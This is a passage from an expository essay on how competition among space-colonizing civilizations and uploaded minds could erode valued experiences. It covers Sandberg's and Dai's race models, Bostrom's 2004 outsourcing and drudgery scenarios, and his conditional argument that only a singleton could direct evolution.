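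Going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed takes three and a half times the energy per kilogram and saves about 9,100 years over a million light-years. If the first to arrive keeps everything, that lead is well worth having. Each further gain in speed takes much more energy and saves less time, and all further gains together can save at most about 1,000 years.

Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what a race of this kind would consume. He assumed that a civilization can turn matter entirely into energy, and that nobody gains by attacking a settled system because its owners could destroy its resources before giving them up. If two groups start at the same place and time with full knowledge of each other, the group with more resources wins by sending probes of the same mass to the same targets a little faster. In that contest, a group's values matter only if they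 affect how many resources it has for the race.

Sandberg also found that waiting can win a race. In one of his examples, a group uses 80% of a solar system to send probes to a target 200 light-years away. They travel at 0.83 of light speed and arrive after 240 years. A weaker group that could reach only 0.55 of light speed would need 361 years, but if it first settles nearby stars and pools their resources, it can get there in 214. It has to gather resources for at least 7 years and no more than 40.

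Sandberg concluded that the energy settlers used for speed would be a very small share of what lies within their reach. By his figures, the matter in one solar system would be enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes, at about 96% of light speed, to each of the 10^22 stars in the reachable universe. Dust and radiation would probably keep probes from going much faster, because at such speeds a grain of dust hits with the force of a bomb and thin gas acts as a beam of protons.

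He made an exception for the number of probes. If both sides already fly at the practical speed limit, each can still improve its chances by sending more probes. Nothing naturally limits the resources this could consume.

### Rivals who keep raising their bids

In 1998, Wei Dai questioned Hanson about property rights and suggested that a race between regions might leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last. Dai returned to the waste caused by a race in an online discussion in 2026, this time arguing the more pessimistic side with a small model of his own.

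Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each gets a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total spending. If one spends *a* and the other *b*, the first ends up with

½ − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

A player gains by spending a little more as long as *b*/(*a* + *b*)² is greater than 1. Since the players are alike, they stop when each has spent a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what it owned. They then split the second galaxy evenly, so each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed on that split in advance, each would have had a whole one. The waste grows with the number of rivals. Ten players who start with a tenth of a galaxy each would together use up nine tenths of the first galaxy.

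In the game, using more resources always wins a larger share. This assumption fits Sandberg's lottery tickets well but fits a contest over speed poorly, because extra resources add little speed near the speed of light. The loss also depends on how much the competitors already own compared with the prize. Two groups who share one solar system and compete for the whole reachable universe can burn no more than that solar system in the first round. Colonies would lose half of everything only if they kept finding and fighting over new prizes about as large as what they already owned.

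Dai thought colonization could still take many generations, with galaxies in place of Hanson's oases. Direct flights might be impractical or uncompetitive beyond some distance, perhaps ten times the usual gap between neighbouring galaxies. If settlers could also turn stars into energy quickly, for instance with small black holes, colonies along the way would be able to race for the next targets and have a reason to.

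Hanson did not estimate what share of resources a race would destroy, but his image of a wildfire that leaves the trunks standing suggests that it could be small. In the illustrative example, a colony spends about 276 years at a star before it launches its seeds. A star like the Sun shines for around ten billion years, so even a colony that captured all its light for 276 years would use less than one part in 30 million of its lifetime output. Almost all of the star's energy would remain for settlers who came later or stayed behind, unless the racers found a way to burn the star itself.

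*Relativistic Colonization*, a post written in response to Armstrong and Sandberg, reaches Hanson's gloomy conclusion by a different argument. It argues that a probe wastes the trip if it lies dormant between galaxies. A probe that gathered matter and copied itself in flight could spread out and arrive all over a galaxy at once, while a dormant probe would still have to send out a second round of probes after it landed. Even if the dormant probe arrived 10,000 years earlier, its copies could cover only a small part of a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide before the others arrived. Probes in flight would then compete for whatever matter lay ahead of them and burn most of it as fuel.

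This is partly right, because faster probes would waste more of the matter they collected. Matter scooped up by a fast probe arrives with a lot of backward momentum, which the probe must throw out behind it to avoid slowing down. Even with a perfect engine, a probe at 0.99 of light speed could keep only about 7% of the energy in that matter for other uses, and at 0.999 only about 2%. It is much less clear that probes could collect very much. The post has no design for a probe that can swallow stars or planets at such speeds, and a reader objected that swerving towards them would cost more time than the extra speed saved. The author replied that probes might instead come to a full stop, but rarely enough to average more than 0.9 of light speed. With so few stops, they might leave much of the matter along the way untouched. The post is therefore best read as a warning that competition could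 be intense even if probes rarely land, and it only weakly supports the claim that most resources would be burned.

### When the race destroys most of the value

A race does the most damage when it has many rounds, each round gives the winners a new prize and a quick way to burn what they hold, and settlers can keep gaining a larger share by burning more until they have little left. The Eudaimonians can then keep up only by burning as much as the Locusts do, and over many generations they could forget why they were racing.

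If a few long flights reach nearly everything, and physical limits cap the useful speed, the race ends before it has used much of the available resources. Eudaimonians who start with a fair share of the resources can then expect to keep roughly that share, provided settled stars are easy to defend. If attackers could take them easily, settlers who stopped to live well would have to devote much of their resources to weapons or lose their stars.

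Even a short race that used almost no resources could lead to great harm afterward. Sandberg drew on earlier work which argues that resources are most valuable in the very far future, when a colder universe allows far more computation for the same energy. Using them too early could reduce the computation they yield by a factor of 10^30. Settlers who feared losing their stars might still burn them at once. Nobody can enforce coordination over large distances, so Sandberg thought that bad or missing ground rules could lead to major waste unless someone fixed the problem before the settlers lost contact.

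One reader of *Relativistic Colonization* concluded that a singleton should form before anyone develops powerful space technology. The post's author disliked the idea and preferred to use the model to work out exactly what coordination would prevent the waste. Much less than a singleton may be enough, given the evidence about speed and energy. Perhaps settlers would only need to divide the galaxies before launch and then keep to that division.

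## Bostrom's 2004 scenarios of evolution without anything we value

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom described two ways in which a civilization could become richer and more capable while losing everything that made it worth having. He worried that this could happen through ordinary trading and copying, even without a race to colonize space. Shulman's Eudaimonians, by contrast, know what they value and only have to preserve it as they spread through space.

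### What past progress shows

Bostrom was arguing against what he called the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. On this view, we have good grounds to expect biological, cultural and technological evolution to keep leading to good outcomes, because evolution has led from microbes to minds and history has led from short, poor lives to longer and richer ones.

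Bostrom objected that much of this progress may have been luck. This is hard to tell because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave anyone around to observe them. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it begins, before anything there can think about its origins. Every thinker would still live on one of the other planets and see an unbroken record of success. Thinkers would see the same record if life succeeded on 99.9% of planets, so it does little to show which is true. In *Existential Risks*, which outlines the evolutionary argument in an appendix, Bostrom made the same point about Earth but warned that the theory of these effects still needed foundational work.

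This objection works best against the older part of the record. Nobody could have wondered about evolution if minds had never evolved, but people could have wondered about it even if most of them still died young. Bostrom's other objection addresses the gains of recent centuries: even if past progress was bound to happen, it may not continue. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) avoided calling the growth of technology "progress", because greater capability does not by definition make things better.

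Bostrom returned to both scenarios in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of that part of the book, one commenter suggested that history looks like improvement because we judge it by the values that won. Another replied that the pharaohs would have envied our painless dentistry. The reply is fair for health and comfort, which people in every era have wanted. But health also makes people more productive, so we can learn little from gains in health about the future of things people value that don't make them more productive.

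### Outsourcing a mind piece by piece

Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploaded minds. As neuroscience improves, engineers learn to separate a mind into modules for tasks such as arithmetic, language and planning. Modules built to a common standard can work with modules from any other mind, so they earn more, which gives everyone a reason to adopt the standard.

An upload that needs its accounts done can then rent an excellent arithmetic module for a few seconds instead of maintaining a mediocre one. Later it can rent a module to put its thoughts into words, and another to examine its goals and manage its property. Bostrom compared uploads who insist on doing this work themselves to people who knit their own cardigans. Such uploads pay more for the same results and gradually become less competitive.

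Each decision to hire a module for some mental function looks sensible. But the process may end in what Bostrom called a "Disneyland without children", an economy far more sophisticated than ours in which modules trade with each other and no one is left to hire them.

Alexander describes a similar process in his 2016 Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about an economy of uploads. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company replaces its workers with robots, and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Then banks that lend only to increase their own value replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials rather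 than into the mother's car. If this happened everywhere, the economy could go on mining, building and even conquering other worlds without benefiting anyone.

The last two replacements are harder to explain. A firm can dismiss its workers to save money, but it cannot dismiss its owners or customers, who have their own property and remain part of the economy as long as they keep it. They would disappear only if they were persuaded to outsource themselves or if agents with no human purposes outgrew them.

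The outsourcing scenario also depends on which grouping of mental abilities is most efficient. If groups about as large and closely connected as a human mind worked best, human-like minds would remain competitive. Bostrom allowed for this but saw no compelling reason to expect it. He also had to assume that the modules would not be conscious, either separately or together, and no accepted theory of consciousness can settle whether that is true.

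Bayesian Investor's *Ems evolve* (2017), a blog post replying to both scenarios, distinguishes losing what we value in one step from losing it in millions of small ones. If the loss came in one step that everyone could recognize, people would go ahead only if they cared very little about what they were losing. Small steps are more dangerous because someone might gladly give up a millionth of the features they value in themselves to get twice as much of the rest, and then receive the same offer again.

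Whether this is a bad bargain depends on how the features are valued. Suppose a person starts with *N* features and values each one separately, in proportion to how much of it there is. After *k* trades, the total value is

(*N* − *k*) × 2^*k*

This rises with every trade until two features are left. Going from two to one doesn't change it, and only the final trade, which removes the last feature, lowers it. Bayesian Investor notes that the loss again comes in a single step, which people have little self-interested reason to take. The small steps do threaten anyone who values the features mainly in combination, as most people probably do. A sense of humour without memory or affection would be worth little, however much of it there was.

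### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting for their own sake. These tastes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might not help anyone in the future. Bostrom suggests that the fittest way of life might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", in a passage quoted in a discussion on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias.

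This scenario requires that play uses time or hardware without bringing enough competitive benefit to make up for it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom acknowledged that play presumably evolved because it helped animals compete, but he argued that nothing guarantees that what helps in future competition will be something we value.

The scenario also requires work to be unrewarding. A commenter on Overcoming Bias answered Bostrom's passage by arguing that redesigned minds could strongly enjoy repetitive work, and that work on the eighth decimal might require complex and challenging thought. Bayesian Investor also expects that minds could enjoy work without losing much of what matters. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom considered this possibility in 2014. Uploads would probably descend from people who like working, and they would be free of some present causes of unhappiness, such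 as injury. But it is unclear whether happiness would make them work harder, and if it did not, competition would not favor keeping it.

A universe of blissfully happy clerks could delight someone who thinks only pleasure matters, but someone who also values friendship, art and parenting would still have lost most of what they cared about.

Alexander had the second reaction. In his review, he imagined employers giving uploads the equivalent of precisely targeted stimulant drugs and taking control of their reward centres. These workers might never think, or want to think, about anything but their task. He saw "almost no interesting difference" between this and an economy with no humans in it, and he was not sure what it would mean for the workers to be conscious.

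Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrated the usefulness of the mind's existing design. Its parts arose because they helped our ancestors compete, he argued, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to start again. Workers who take breaks get more done, and motivation does not seem to be the main reason. A wandering mind can find hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who also build relationships. Hanson added that Alexander, who wrote long essays while working a demanding job as a psychiatrist, was the kind of person that people in an upload economy would want to copy with little change.

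This is a good reason to expect that the first uploads would still daydream and make friends, but it is less reassuring about their distant successors. One commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that if someone got a single upload to do the same work with 10% less processing power, its copies could take over a whole industry. The rewards for such research would be huge, and a habit like daydreaming would be safe only until someone found a way to get its benefits with less processing power. Hanson wrote that he offered no long-term assurances.

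Bayesian Investor suggests that all work and no fun might also be temporary, since people could turn to fun once they had put all local matter to use and sent out their probes. This is Shulman's strategy of waiting, applied to work, and it has the same weaknesses: constant defence might be necessary, and carrying the instructions for valuing fun would take a small amount of resources.

### Why present comfort is weak evidence

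People in rich countries have few children and a good deal of leisure, and nobody has outcompeted them yet. Bostrom explains this by saying that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that our inherited desires have not had time to adjust to current conditions. In the shorter version of *The Future of Humanity*, he wrote that if these conditions lasted long enough, we should expect people to evolve an aversion to contraceptives and a strong desire for big families. They might also become less inclined to spend many years in education.

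Culture could produce the same results faster than genes. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and sees large families as a blessing. The average Hutterite woman in the study he cited had nine children, and the group had grown even though many members left. If half the children left and the rest had families of the same size, the group would still more than double each generation.

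For now, people can live comfortably because humans reproduce slowly. When Bostrom was writing, the world's population was growing at just over 1% a year and its economy at about 3%, so average income was rising. Uploads could reverse this, because copying one might take only minutes or hours. They might also adapt faster, since, as Bostrom noted in *Existential Risks*, an upload able to foresee where evolution was heading could modify itself right away, without waiting to be outcompeted.

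Ten years before Bostrom's essay, Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that fast, cheap copying of uploads might once again make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values. He expected wages to fall and total wealth to rise, and he thought most uploads would value life even when it was hard or short.

Settling space would not provide enough resources to keep up with unlimited copying. Even if settlers spread in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they have reached after *t* years is proportional to *t*³. Its yearly growth rate is about 3/*t*, which is 3% after a century, 1% after three centuries and 0.1% after three thousand years. An exponentially growing population keeps growing at the same rate.

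If resources are evenly spread and the population grows by 1% a year, resources per person start to fall after year 300. By year 3,000, the volume is 1,000 times what it was in year 300, but the population is about 500 billion times as large. Each person would have about one 500-millionth as much as in year 300. Either deliberate limits or scarcity would have curbed reproduction long before then.

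Wealth matters in Bostrom's scenarios because it lets uploads do things that don't cover their own costs. An upload that earns barely enough to rent the computer it runs on may have to stop existing if it spends an afternoon on music, while one with plenty of savings can afford to.

### Art and play as costly signals

More hopefully, art and play could survive because they take effort and resources. A weak peacock would have trouble growing and carrying a good tail, so a good tail is fairly reliable evidence of health. Biologists call this costly signalling. Music, humour and art may have evolved partly because they show intelligence and energy, which are hard to fake. If future minds also need to impress partners and allies, they might keep making art for the same reason.

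Bostrom gave three replies in 2004. First, much human display is connected with courtship, which uploads might not need because they could reproduce by copying themselves. Second, uploads might have better ways to prove their abilities. Lenders already trust bank records more than an expensive watch, and an upload could let an auditor test it or inspect its code. Third, a costly display may have no value in itself. At some potlatches, ceremonies held by peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast, rival chiefs competed by destroying their own property.

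Hanson was more optimistic about courtship. On Overcoming Bias, he argued that our descendants would not waste all the design effort evolution had put into our mental equipment for sex, because that equipment is also a powerful tool for managing relationships. A commenter answered that people already have reliable and intimate allies they do not have sex with.

The reading group also discussed why people still use many signals that seem inefficient. One commenter thought that humans probably have built-in adaptations for appreciating some kinds of art and play, and that evolution may not have had time to remove them. That would only delay the loss of art and play. Another commenter mentioned the theory that education mainly signals conformity, which is hard to signal in a new way. This gives somewhat more hope, because an inefficient custom could last a long time if the first person to drop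 it looked unreliable. But the same pressure would protect any established custom, whether or not it was worth having.

### Extinction and a shrinking share

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom called people who spend some of their resources on unproductive activities "hobbyists". In 2004 he wrote about eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and spend some resources on activities worth doing for their own sake. Competitors could displace them either by reducing their share of all resources or by driving them to extinction.

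Whether eudaemonic agents disappear or only lose ground relative to others depends heavily on property rights. They would only lose ground if owners could be nearly certain of keeping what they own, even across cosmic distances. Bostrom thought property rights this secure would be hard to enforce. Without them, agents that spend nothing on hobbies would compete more efficiently for the same resources, and the eudaemonic agents might disappear.

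In 2002, Bostrom wrote that if eudaemonic agents survived but their share shrank, this "may or may not" be an existential disaster, depending on how much potential was lost. In 2004, he counted both this and their extinction as disasters, because even if some survived, nearly all resources could end up supporting nothing of value.

This judgment compares the future with what it could have been rather than with the present. If eudaemonic agents kept 1% of a galaxy, they might still have far more art and friendship than exists on Earth today, but the other 99% could have supported much more. Bayesian Investor sees no large problem with minds that lack what we value if their owners fully control them, but worries that if such minds settle galaxies, there is no obvious limit to how much of the universe they could fill.

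### Would competition remove consciousness?

Selection can remove consciousness only if some other system does the same work more efficiently. If consciousness is just certain kinds of useful processing, nobody can remove it and keep that processing. Competitors would have to find a different process that achieves the same result. The outsourcing scenario describes how they might do so, and it does not require philosophical zombies, imaginary beings exactly like us except that they have no experience.

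In Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Permanence* (2002), species travel between the stars for millions of years, but toolmaking turns out not to require consciousness, which "appears to be a phase". Milan Ćirković's paper, also titled *Permanence*, considers this idea as a possible explanation for why we have not met aliens. On this view, conscious toolmaking is an adaptation like any other, so it lasts only while conditions favour it.

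*Fermi's Paradox* (2009) calls the idea intriguing but says it has many difficulties, and criticizes the almost automatic assumption that all evolution is a matter of adaptation. This criticism is also relevant to Bostrom's scenario, because a trait can persist as a side effect of something useful. If consciousness adds no disadvantage of its own, losing it would not help a mind compete.

Others have asked whether competition might produce values like ours again. In December 2025, Millidge argued in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that human values are not arbitrary, because they evolved through the same Malthusian competition that made life complex. If so, similar pressures might favour similar values in other minds. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* objected that a sufficiently capable agent does not need curiosity or play,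 because it can work out when exploring or playing would be useful and do so strategically. Such an agent might also behave like a friend for as long as that was useful, which the commenter did not regard as real friendship. Carlsmith likewise lists consciousness among the values that may be inherently uncompetitive.

These scenarios rest on argument, since nobody has been able to observe minds under such competition. Bostrom saw no strong reason to think that either scenario would happen by default, or that it would not. He had described his earlier outline in *Existential Risks* as a "suggestive narrative" and not a rigorous proof. The scenarios therefore give us a reason not to trust evolution, but they do not predict where it will lead. Restoring that trust would require showing that consciousness and play will remain advantageous even in minds very different from ours. Hanson's defence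 of breaks and wandering thoughts is a start, but he meant it for the early years of an upload economy.

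## Bostrom's 2004 argument that only a singleton can control evolution

If people cannot rely on evolution to preserve what they value, they could try to steer it. Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that in some circumstances nothing short of a worldwide policy to change the fitness function of future minds could prevent a disaster. He had begun the essay in 2001 and outlined it in 2002 in *Existential Risks*. The reasoning can be set out in eight steps:

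1. In uncontrolled competition, agents that spend nothing on activities worth having for their own sake grow faster than eudaemonic agents.
2. The difference lasts long enough for them to wipe out eudaemonic agents or leave them with a negligible share of resources.
3. To avoid this, people must either stop such agents from arising or change the fitness function so that they no longer grow faster.
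4. Stopping them from arising will not be enough.
5. So people must change the fitness function.
6. If only some societies do so, the others will outgrow and eventually displace them.
7. So the policy must cover every society that could compete, and it must last.
8. Only a singleton could maintain such a policy.

Bostrom's scenarios of outsourced minds and endless drudgery are meant to make the first two steps believable. The 2002 outline then goes straight to changing the fitness function, which Bostrom called "directed evolution". Steps 3 and 4 add the obvious alternative, which must fail for the rest of the argument to work.

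### Stopping harmful variants from arising

Selection needs variation. If every mind, including every new one, had a taste for music and friendship, competition could not favour minds without it. A society might therefore forbid people to create minds that care only about output, and leave everything else alone.

Such a ban would have to be almost perfect. If one mind in a population of ten billion loses its hobbies, and the number of its copies then grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, the copies will make up half the population after about 2,300 years. Uploads might copy themselves in hours, and if the advantage were one percentage point a day, the same change would take a little over six years.

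Bostrom drew a similar distinction between kinds of technology in *Existential Risks*. An imperfectly enforced ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough, because small breaches do little damage. With a machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could cause an existential catastrophe. A mind that copies itself and multiplies faster than its competitors is more like the machine, although it would usually leave more time to respond.

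New variants could come from many sources. Minds that learn will change in ways their designers did not foresee, and minds that swap modules can produce combinations nobody has tried. If a mind had 100 modules and each came in ten versions, there would be 10^100 possible minds, far too many for anyone to inspect in advance. Nearly all of them might be useless, but anyone enforcing the ban would have to catch the few useful ones.

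Some people would also want to become such minds. When Bostrom announced his finished essay on a mailing list for futurists, Sebastian Hagen replied that turning himself into an all-work-and-no-fun mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. He noted that Bostrom's policy would probably penalize some of his future selves. Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, was alarmed by how cheerfully Hagen said this. One person's reply doesn't show how common the wish is, but if minds are easy to copy, even a rare wish could produce many of them.

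A more drastic way to prevent variants is to stop people and minds from changing at all. Bostrom considered a parallel case in *The Future of Humanity*, asking whether humanity might permanently give up technological development. Enough people would have to want this, carry it out everywhere so that no country or underground movement could continue the research, and keep it up for tens of thousands of years or more. Bostrom added that the means of doing this, such as worldwide surveillance or mind control, might transform human life as deeply as the technology would have.

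A freeze on new kinds of minds faces the same difficulties, and it might not be worth having even if it worked. In 2002 Bostrom counted a static society that permanently blocks progress as an existential disaster, with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as his example. People who froze society to preserve what they value would lose any better things they might have discovered.

Prevention can still help, because a ban that stops nine variants out of ten leaves fewer for other policies to deal with. But a ban is unlikely to be enough alone, and the more complete it is, the more it resembles the global control that the argument is supposed to show we need.

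### Taxes and subsidies for ways of life

The other remedy allows variants to arise but changes how well they do. Bostrom's example in the 2002 outline is a tax on agents without hobbies, which could make agents with hobbies competitive again.

In the outsourcing scenario, the authority could tax the renting of mental functions. If an upload saves ten dollars a month by hiring a module to put its thoughts into words, a tax of twelve dollars a month would make it cheaper for the upload to do this itself. A subsidy for minds that remain whole would have much the same effect.

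A policy like this could still allow competition. Assadi points out that a society that has chosen its future could have firms competing for customers and politicians for votes, as long as someone set up the competition for a purpose. The authority would only need to prevent agents from gaining by giving up what it wants to protect. It could also correct its mistakes by raising a tax once it notices that some unwelcome type is spreading.

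Deciding whom to pay would be much harder. If the authority subsidized music, selection would favour whoever could produce something that counted as music with the fewest resources. If it subsidized consciousness, it would need a test for consciousness, but there is no accepted theory to base it on. Hanson's point that breaks and friendships help people work makes the decision harder still, because daydreaming could be a hobby for one mind and help another work. Agents would gain by passing the tests without deserving the subsidy, and over many generations they would become very good at it, so the authority would have to keep revising the tests. A singleton would be in a better position to do this than a government with rivals, but the argument works only if the singleton succeeds for as long as there is anyone to tax.

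### Why private wealth might not be enough

Rich eudaemonic agents might not need a tax authority, because they could live as they like on their own property and pay others to live well too. Relying on them has three problems.

They can live this way only while they keep their property, which Bostrom thought would be hard to guarantee. If weak property rights force owners to guard what they have, hobbies become a further disadvantage, because an agent that spends income on concerts has less left for guards than a neighbour that doesn't.

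Owners may also change their minds. Suppose that each year one eudaemonic owner in a thousand loses interest in hobbies, and none ever regains it. After 1,000 years about 37% of them are left, and after 5,000 years fewer than 1%, even though nobody has stolen anything. The example assumes that the drift runs only one way, whereas in reality people also take up hobbies. A market supplies what owners want at the time, so it would not reverse this drift. Assadi warns that competition may change what people value before anyone can choose the future, in which case the choice will reflect the changed values. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, expects values to drift even without much selection, since they drift today, when evolutionary pressure on human values is fairly weak.

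Finally, when somebody pays to improve the future, everyone who cares about it benefits, whether or not they contributed. Suppose a million people would each pay one cent for a certain eudaemonic mind to exist, and the mind costs a dollar. Together they value it at 10,000 dollars, but anyone who pays the dollar alone gets only one cent's worth of satisfaction, so a self-interested person will wait for somebody else to pay. Economists call this kind of good a public good, and markets tend to provide too little of it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom described reducing existential risk as a global public good that benefits all future generations, and he included evolutionary loss of value among the risks. The shortfall is worse because future generations cannot contribute now.

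An ordinary government could do something about all three problems inside its borders by protecting property, teaching children to enjoy music, and funding public goods out of taxes. But it would still have to compete with its neighbours.

### Selection between blocs

Suppose any agent can earn a return of 3% a year on its resources. Agents without hobbies reinvest all of it, so they grow at 3%. Eudaemonic agents spend a third of it on living well and grow at 2%. In one bloc of states, each type owns half the resources. The bloc takes 0.5% of the resources of agents without hobbies each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents. Both types then grow at 2.5%, and selection between them stops.

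A rival outside the bloc, with no hobbies and no tax, grows at 3%. Selection now acts between blocs instead of between individuals. The ratio of the bloc's resources to the rival's shrinks half as fast as the ratio of the eudaemonic agents' resources to their competitors' would have shrunk inside the bloc. If the bloc starts with 99% of the world's resources, it has half of them after about 920 years and 1% after about 1,840.

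The more hobbies a bloc supports, the faster it loses:

| Eudaemonic share of the bloc | Growth of everyone in the bloc | Growth of the rival | Years for the bloc to fall from 99% of the world to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 3% | 4,600 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3% | 920 |
| 90% | 2.1% | 3% | 510 |

Each year, the bloc falls behind its rival by the share of its resources that goes into hobbies. Taxes can spread this loss over more people, but they don't reduce the bloc's total loss. The tax still helps eudaemonic agents a little. In the evenly divided bloc, they fall behind the rival by half a percentage point a year instead of a whole one.

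If the same tax applied everywhere, no rival could exploit it, but the world's total resources would still grow more slowly. After 1,000 years at 2.5% they would be about one 150th of what they would have been at 3%. Hagen complained that the policy could make problem-solving much less efficient. Wilson answered that lower efficiency only means that things take longer, so there is no hurry once people have dealt with competition. That is a good answer if growth eventually reaches the same physical limits either way, but it doesn't help anybody who hoped to benefit sooner.

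This is why step 7 requires the policy to cover everyone. Voluntary agreement is hard to reach because each society would like the others to sign while it stays out, and the last few holdouts can demand almost any payment for signing. Writing about dangerous technologies in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom noted that strategic bargaining could make it infeasible to bribe every irresponsible party into a treaty, even one that would leave everybody better off.

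The policy must also last. Assadi observes that a world government that broke up into competing states after a million years would have covered only a tiny part of the time the Earth will remain habitable. On the figures above, competition could then undo the effects of that protection within a few thousand years.

### Whether a small penalty has to be fatal

The loss shown in the table depends on the growth penalty multiplied by the length of the contest. Suppose a bloc that owns half the world grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than its rival. After a century it still has 47.5% of the world, but after 10,000 years it has less than 0.005%. If ownership of all resources became permanent after the first century, the penalty would barely reduce the bloc's share.

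Internal quarrels, like hobbies, can slow a bloc's growth. A bloc that has settled its quarrels may save more on weapons and lawsuits than it spends on concerts, and it would then outgrow any less organized rival. But it might eventually meet a rival that is just as well organized and has no concerts, and in the very long run this is the comparison that matters. Step 6 therefore depends on such a rival appearing while there is still something to compete for.

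Many practices that look like handicaps have survived for a long time. Assadi mentions countries that regulate civilian nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and lasting features of some political constitutions and world religions. These examples provide little evidence about the argument, because a practice that lowers a society's annual growth rate by 0.01 percentage points would take about 46,000 years to fall from 99% of the world to half, and no constitution is nearly that old.

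Paul Christiano made a more fundamental objection in 2013, which Tomasik discusses. He argued that altruists can compete by gathering resources first and spending them later, much as Shulman's Eudaimonians put off good lives until they had finished expanding. On this view, selection favors patience rather than selfishness. Investors who can wait earn higher returns, and people who care about government in a hundred years can work on that while others try to win this year's contests.

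Such patience is consistent with the first step of Bostrom's argument, which is about agents that spend resources on good activities now. Christiano's altruists spend nothing on those activities until they themselves are safe, so they have no competitive disadvantage. Competition could therefore eliminate eudaemonic agents for a very long time without eliminating everyone who intends to bring them back.

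Tomasik thought this made it plausible that altruism would not disappear. He doubted that altruists would do more than survive, because companies, armies and rich egoists also plan strategically, and an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as an altruist. He expected much of today's altruism to vanish, since it comes from emotions that selection might weed out. He was also wary of this whole style of reasoning, which Christiano and Bostrom both use, because it is often easy to construct convincing theoretical arguments for opposite conclusions.

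### Alliances that hold

Even without a worldwide tax, eudaemonic agents might survive by joining an alliance that later defeats the others. This could work if agents can bind themselves permanently to alliances early on, when nobody knows which will win, and each alliance promises its members a fixed share of whatever it gains. Some eudaemonic agents would have skills or property that make them useful allies at that stage. If their alliance wins, they receive their share and can spend it as they please.

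The promise has to hold even when it becomes a burden to keep. Assadi illustrates the problem with two countries that agree on the odds of a war between them. If the first country has a 60% chance of winning, it could take 60% of the disputed resources without a fight. But those resources make it stronger, and nothing stops it from making new demands. Eudaemonic allies would be in the position of the second country. The others need them at first, but after the victory, keeping the promise to them only uses up resources.

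Alliances that keep such promises are also at a disadvantage against alliances that never made any, for the same reason that the taxed bloc loses to its rival. So this strategy works only if the contest is short or the alliance has other advantages that compensate. Copies of a single upload, for instance, might trust each other fairly easily, but their alliance would protect eudaemonic life only if the original upload valued it.

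If the alliance wins and holds together, it can prevent threats to its supremacy and decide how to divide up its territory. It then meets the definition of a singleton that Bostrom gave in *What is a Singleton?* This outcome is therefore consistent with his claim that only a singleton can control evolution, even though the alliance might have begun with no plan to govern anything. If several alliances instead fought each other to a standstill, there would be no singleton, and each would still be under pressure to drop its eudaemonic members.

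### How much the word "only" claims

The alliance case shows how much the conclusion depends on the definition of a singleton. By step 7, the argument has established that something must control how fast different ways of life grow, over the entire domain of competition, and must keep this control against every challenge. A singleton is more or less anything that can do this. Step 8 therefore adds very little, so a critic of the conclusion has to dispute an earlier step.

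A critic might propose that independent states sign a narrow treaty that taxes agents without hobbies and leaves everything else to each state. The signatories must be able to defeat or outbid the strongest defector. If they can, a defender of the argument may reply that together they are already most of a singleton. Assadi finds a similar ambiguity in the American states under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. He is unsure whether they were one state or many, and a worldwide confederation of the same type could count as either a world government or strong coordination among governments. Assadi lists these as two separate ways to avoid an evolutionary future. Bostrom could count both as singletons, so part of their apparent disagreement is about what "singleton" means.

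The meaning of "singleton" matters because it affects what people will do. Someone who concludes that the world needs one might draft a treaty, campaign for a world parliament, spread a moral code or try to build a machine that nobody can resist. These projects differ greatly in their chances of success and in how they could go wrong, so an argument that supports them all equally gives no reason to choose any particular one.

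Being a singleton is also not enough to control evolution, since a machine that only kept the peace could count as one. Wilson pointed out in his mailing-list message that even if a machine he called a "Sysop" stopped minds from harming each other, those with subjective experience would still compete with those without it, unless something kept them apart. Minds with subjective experience could therefore disappear even in a peaceful universe.

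Bostrom's definition allowed universally shared values to count as a singleton. Suppose competition eliminated everyone except minds devoted to maximizing total economic output. They would all have the same goal, so the dystopia that a singleton was supposed to prevent would itself be a singleton. This would not follow if each mind wanted only more copies of itself, because their goals would conflict. Still, the possibility is a good reason to read "only a singleton could prevent this" as stating one necessary condition. To prevent the dystopia, the singleton must also want to protect eudaemonic life, know how to recognize it, and still want to protect it once the singleton has no rivals.

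### What the argument leaves open

Bostrom made a conditional case for a singleton and did not claim to have shown that the world needs one. The remedy in his 2004 essay applies "under certain conditions". In his 2002 outline, he wrote that directed evolution "may be" the only way to avoid the loss, and that a singleton "may be" the only way to make directed evolution work. The outline's last step is that an evolutionary disaster may result if no singleton forms and future conditions do not favour the activities we value. Somebody who expects future conditions to favour those activities can accept all of this and see no need for a singleton.

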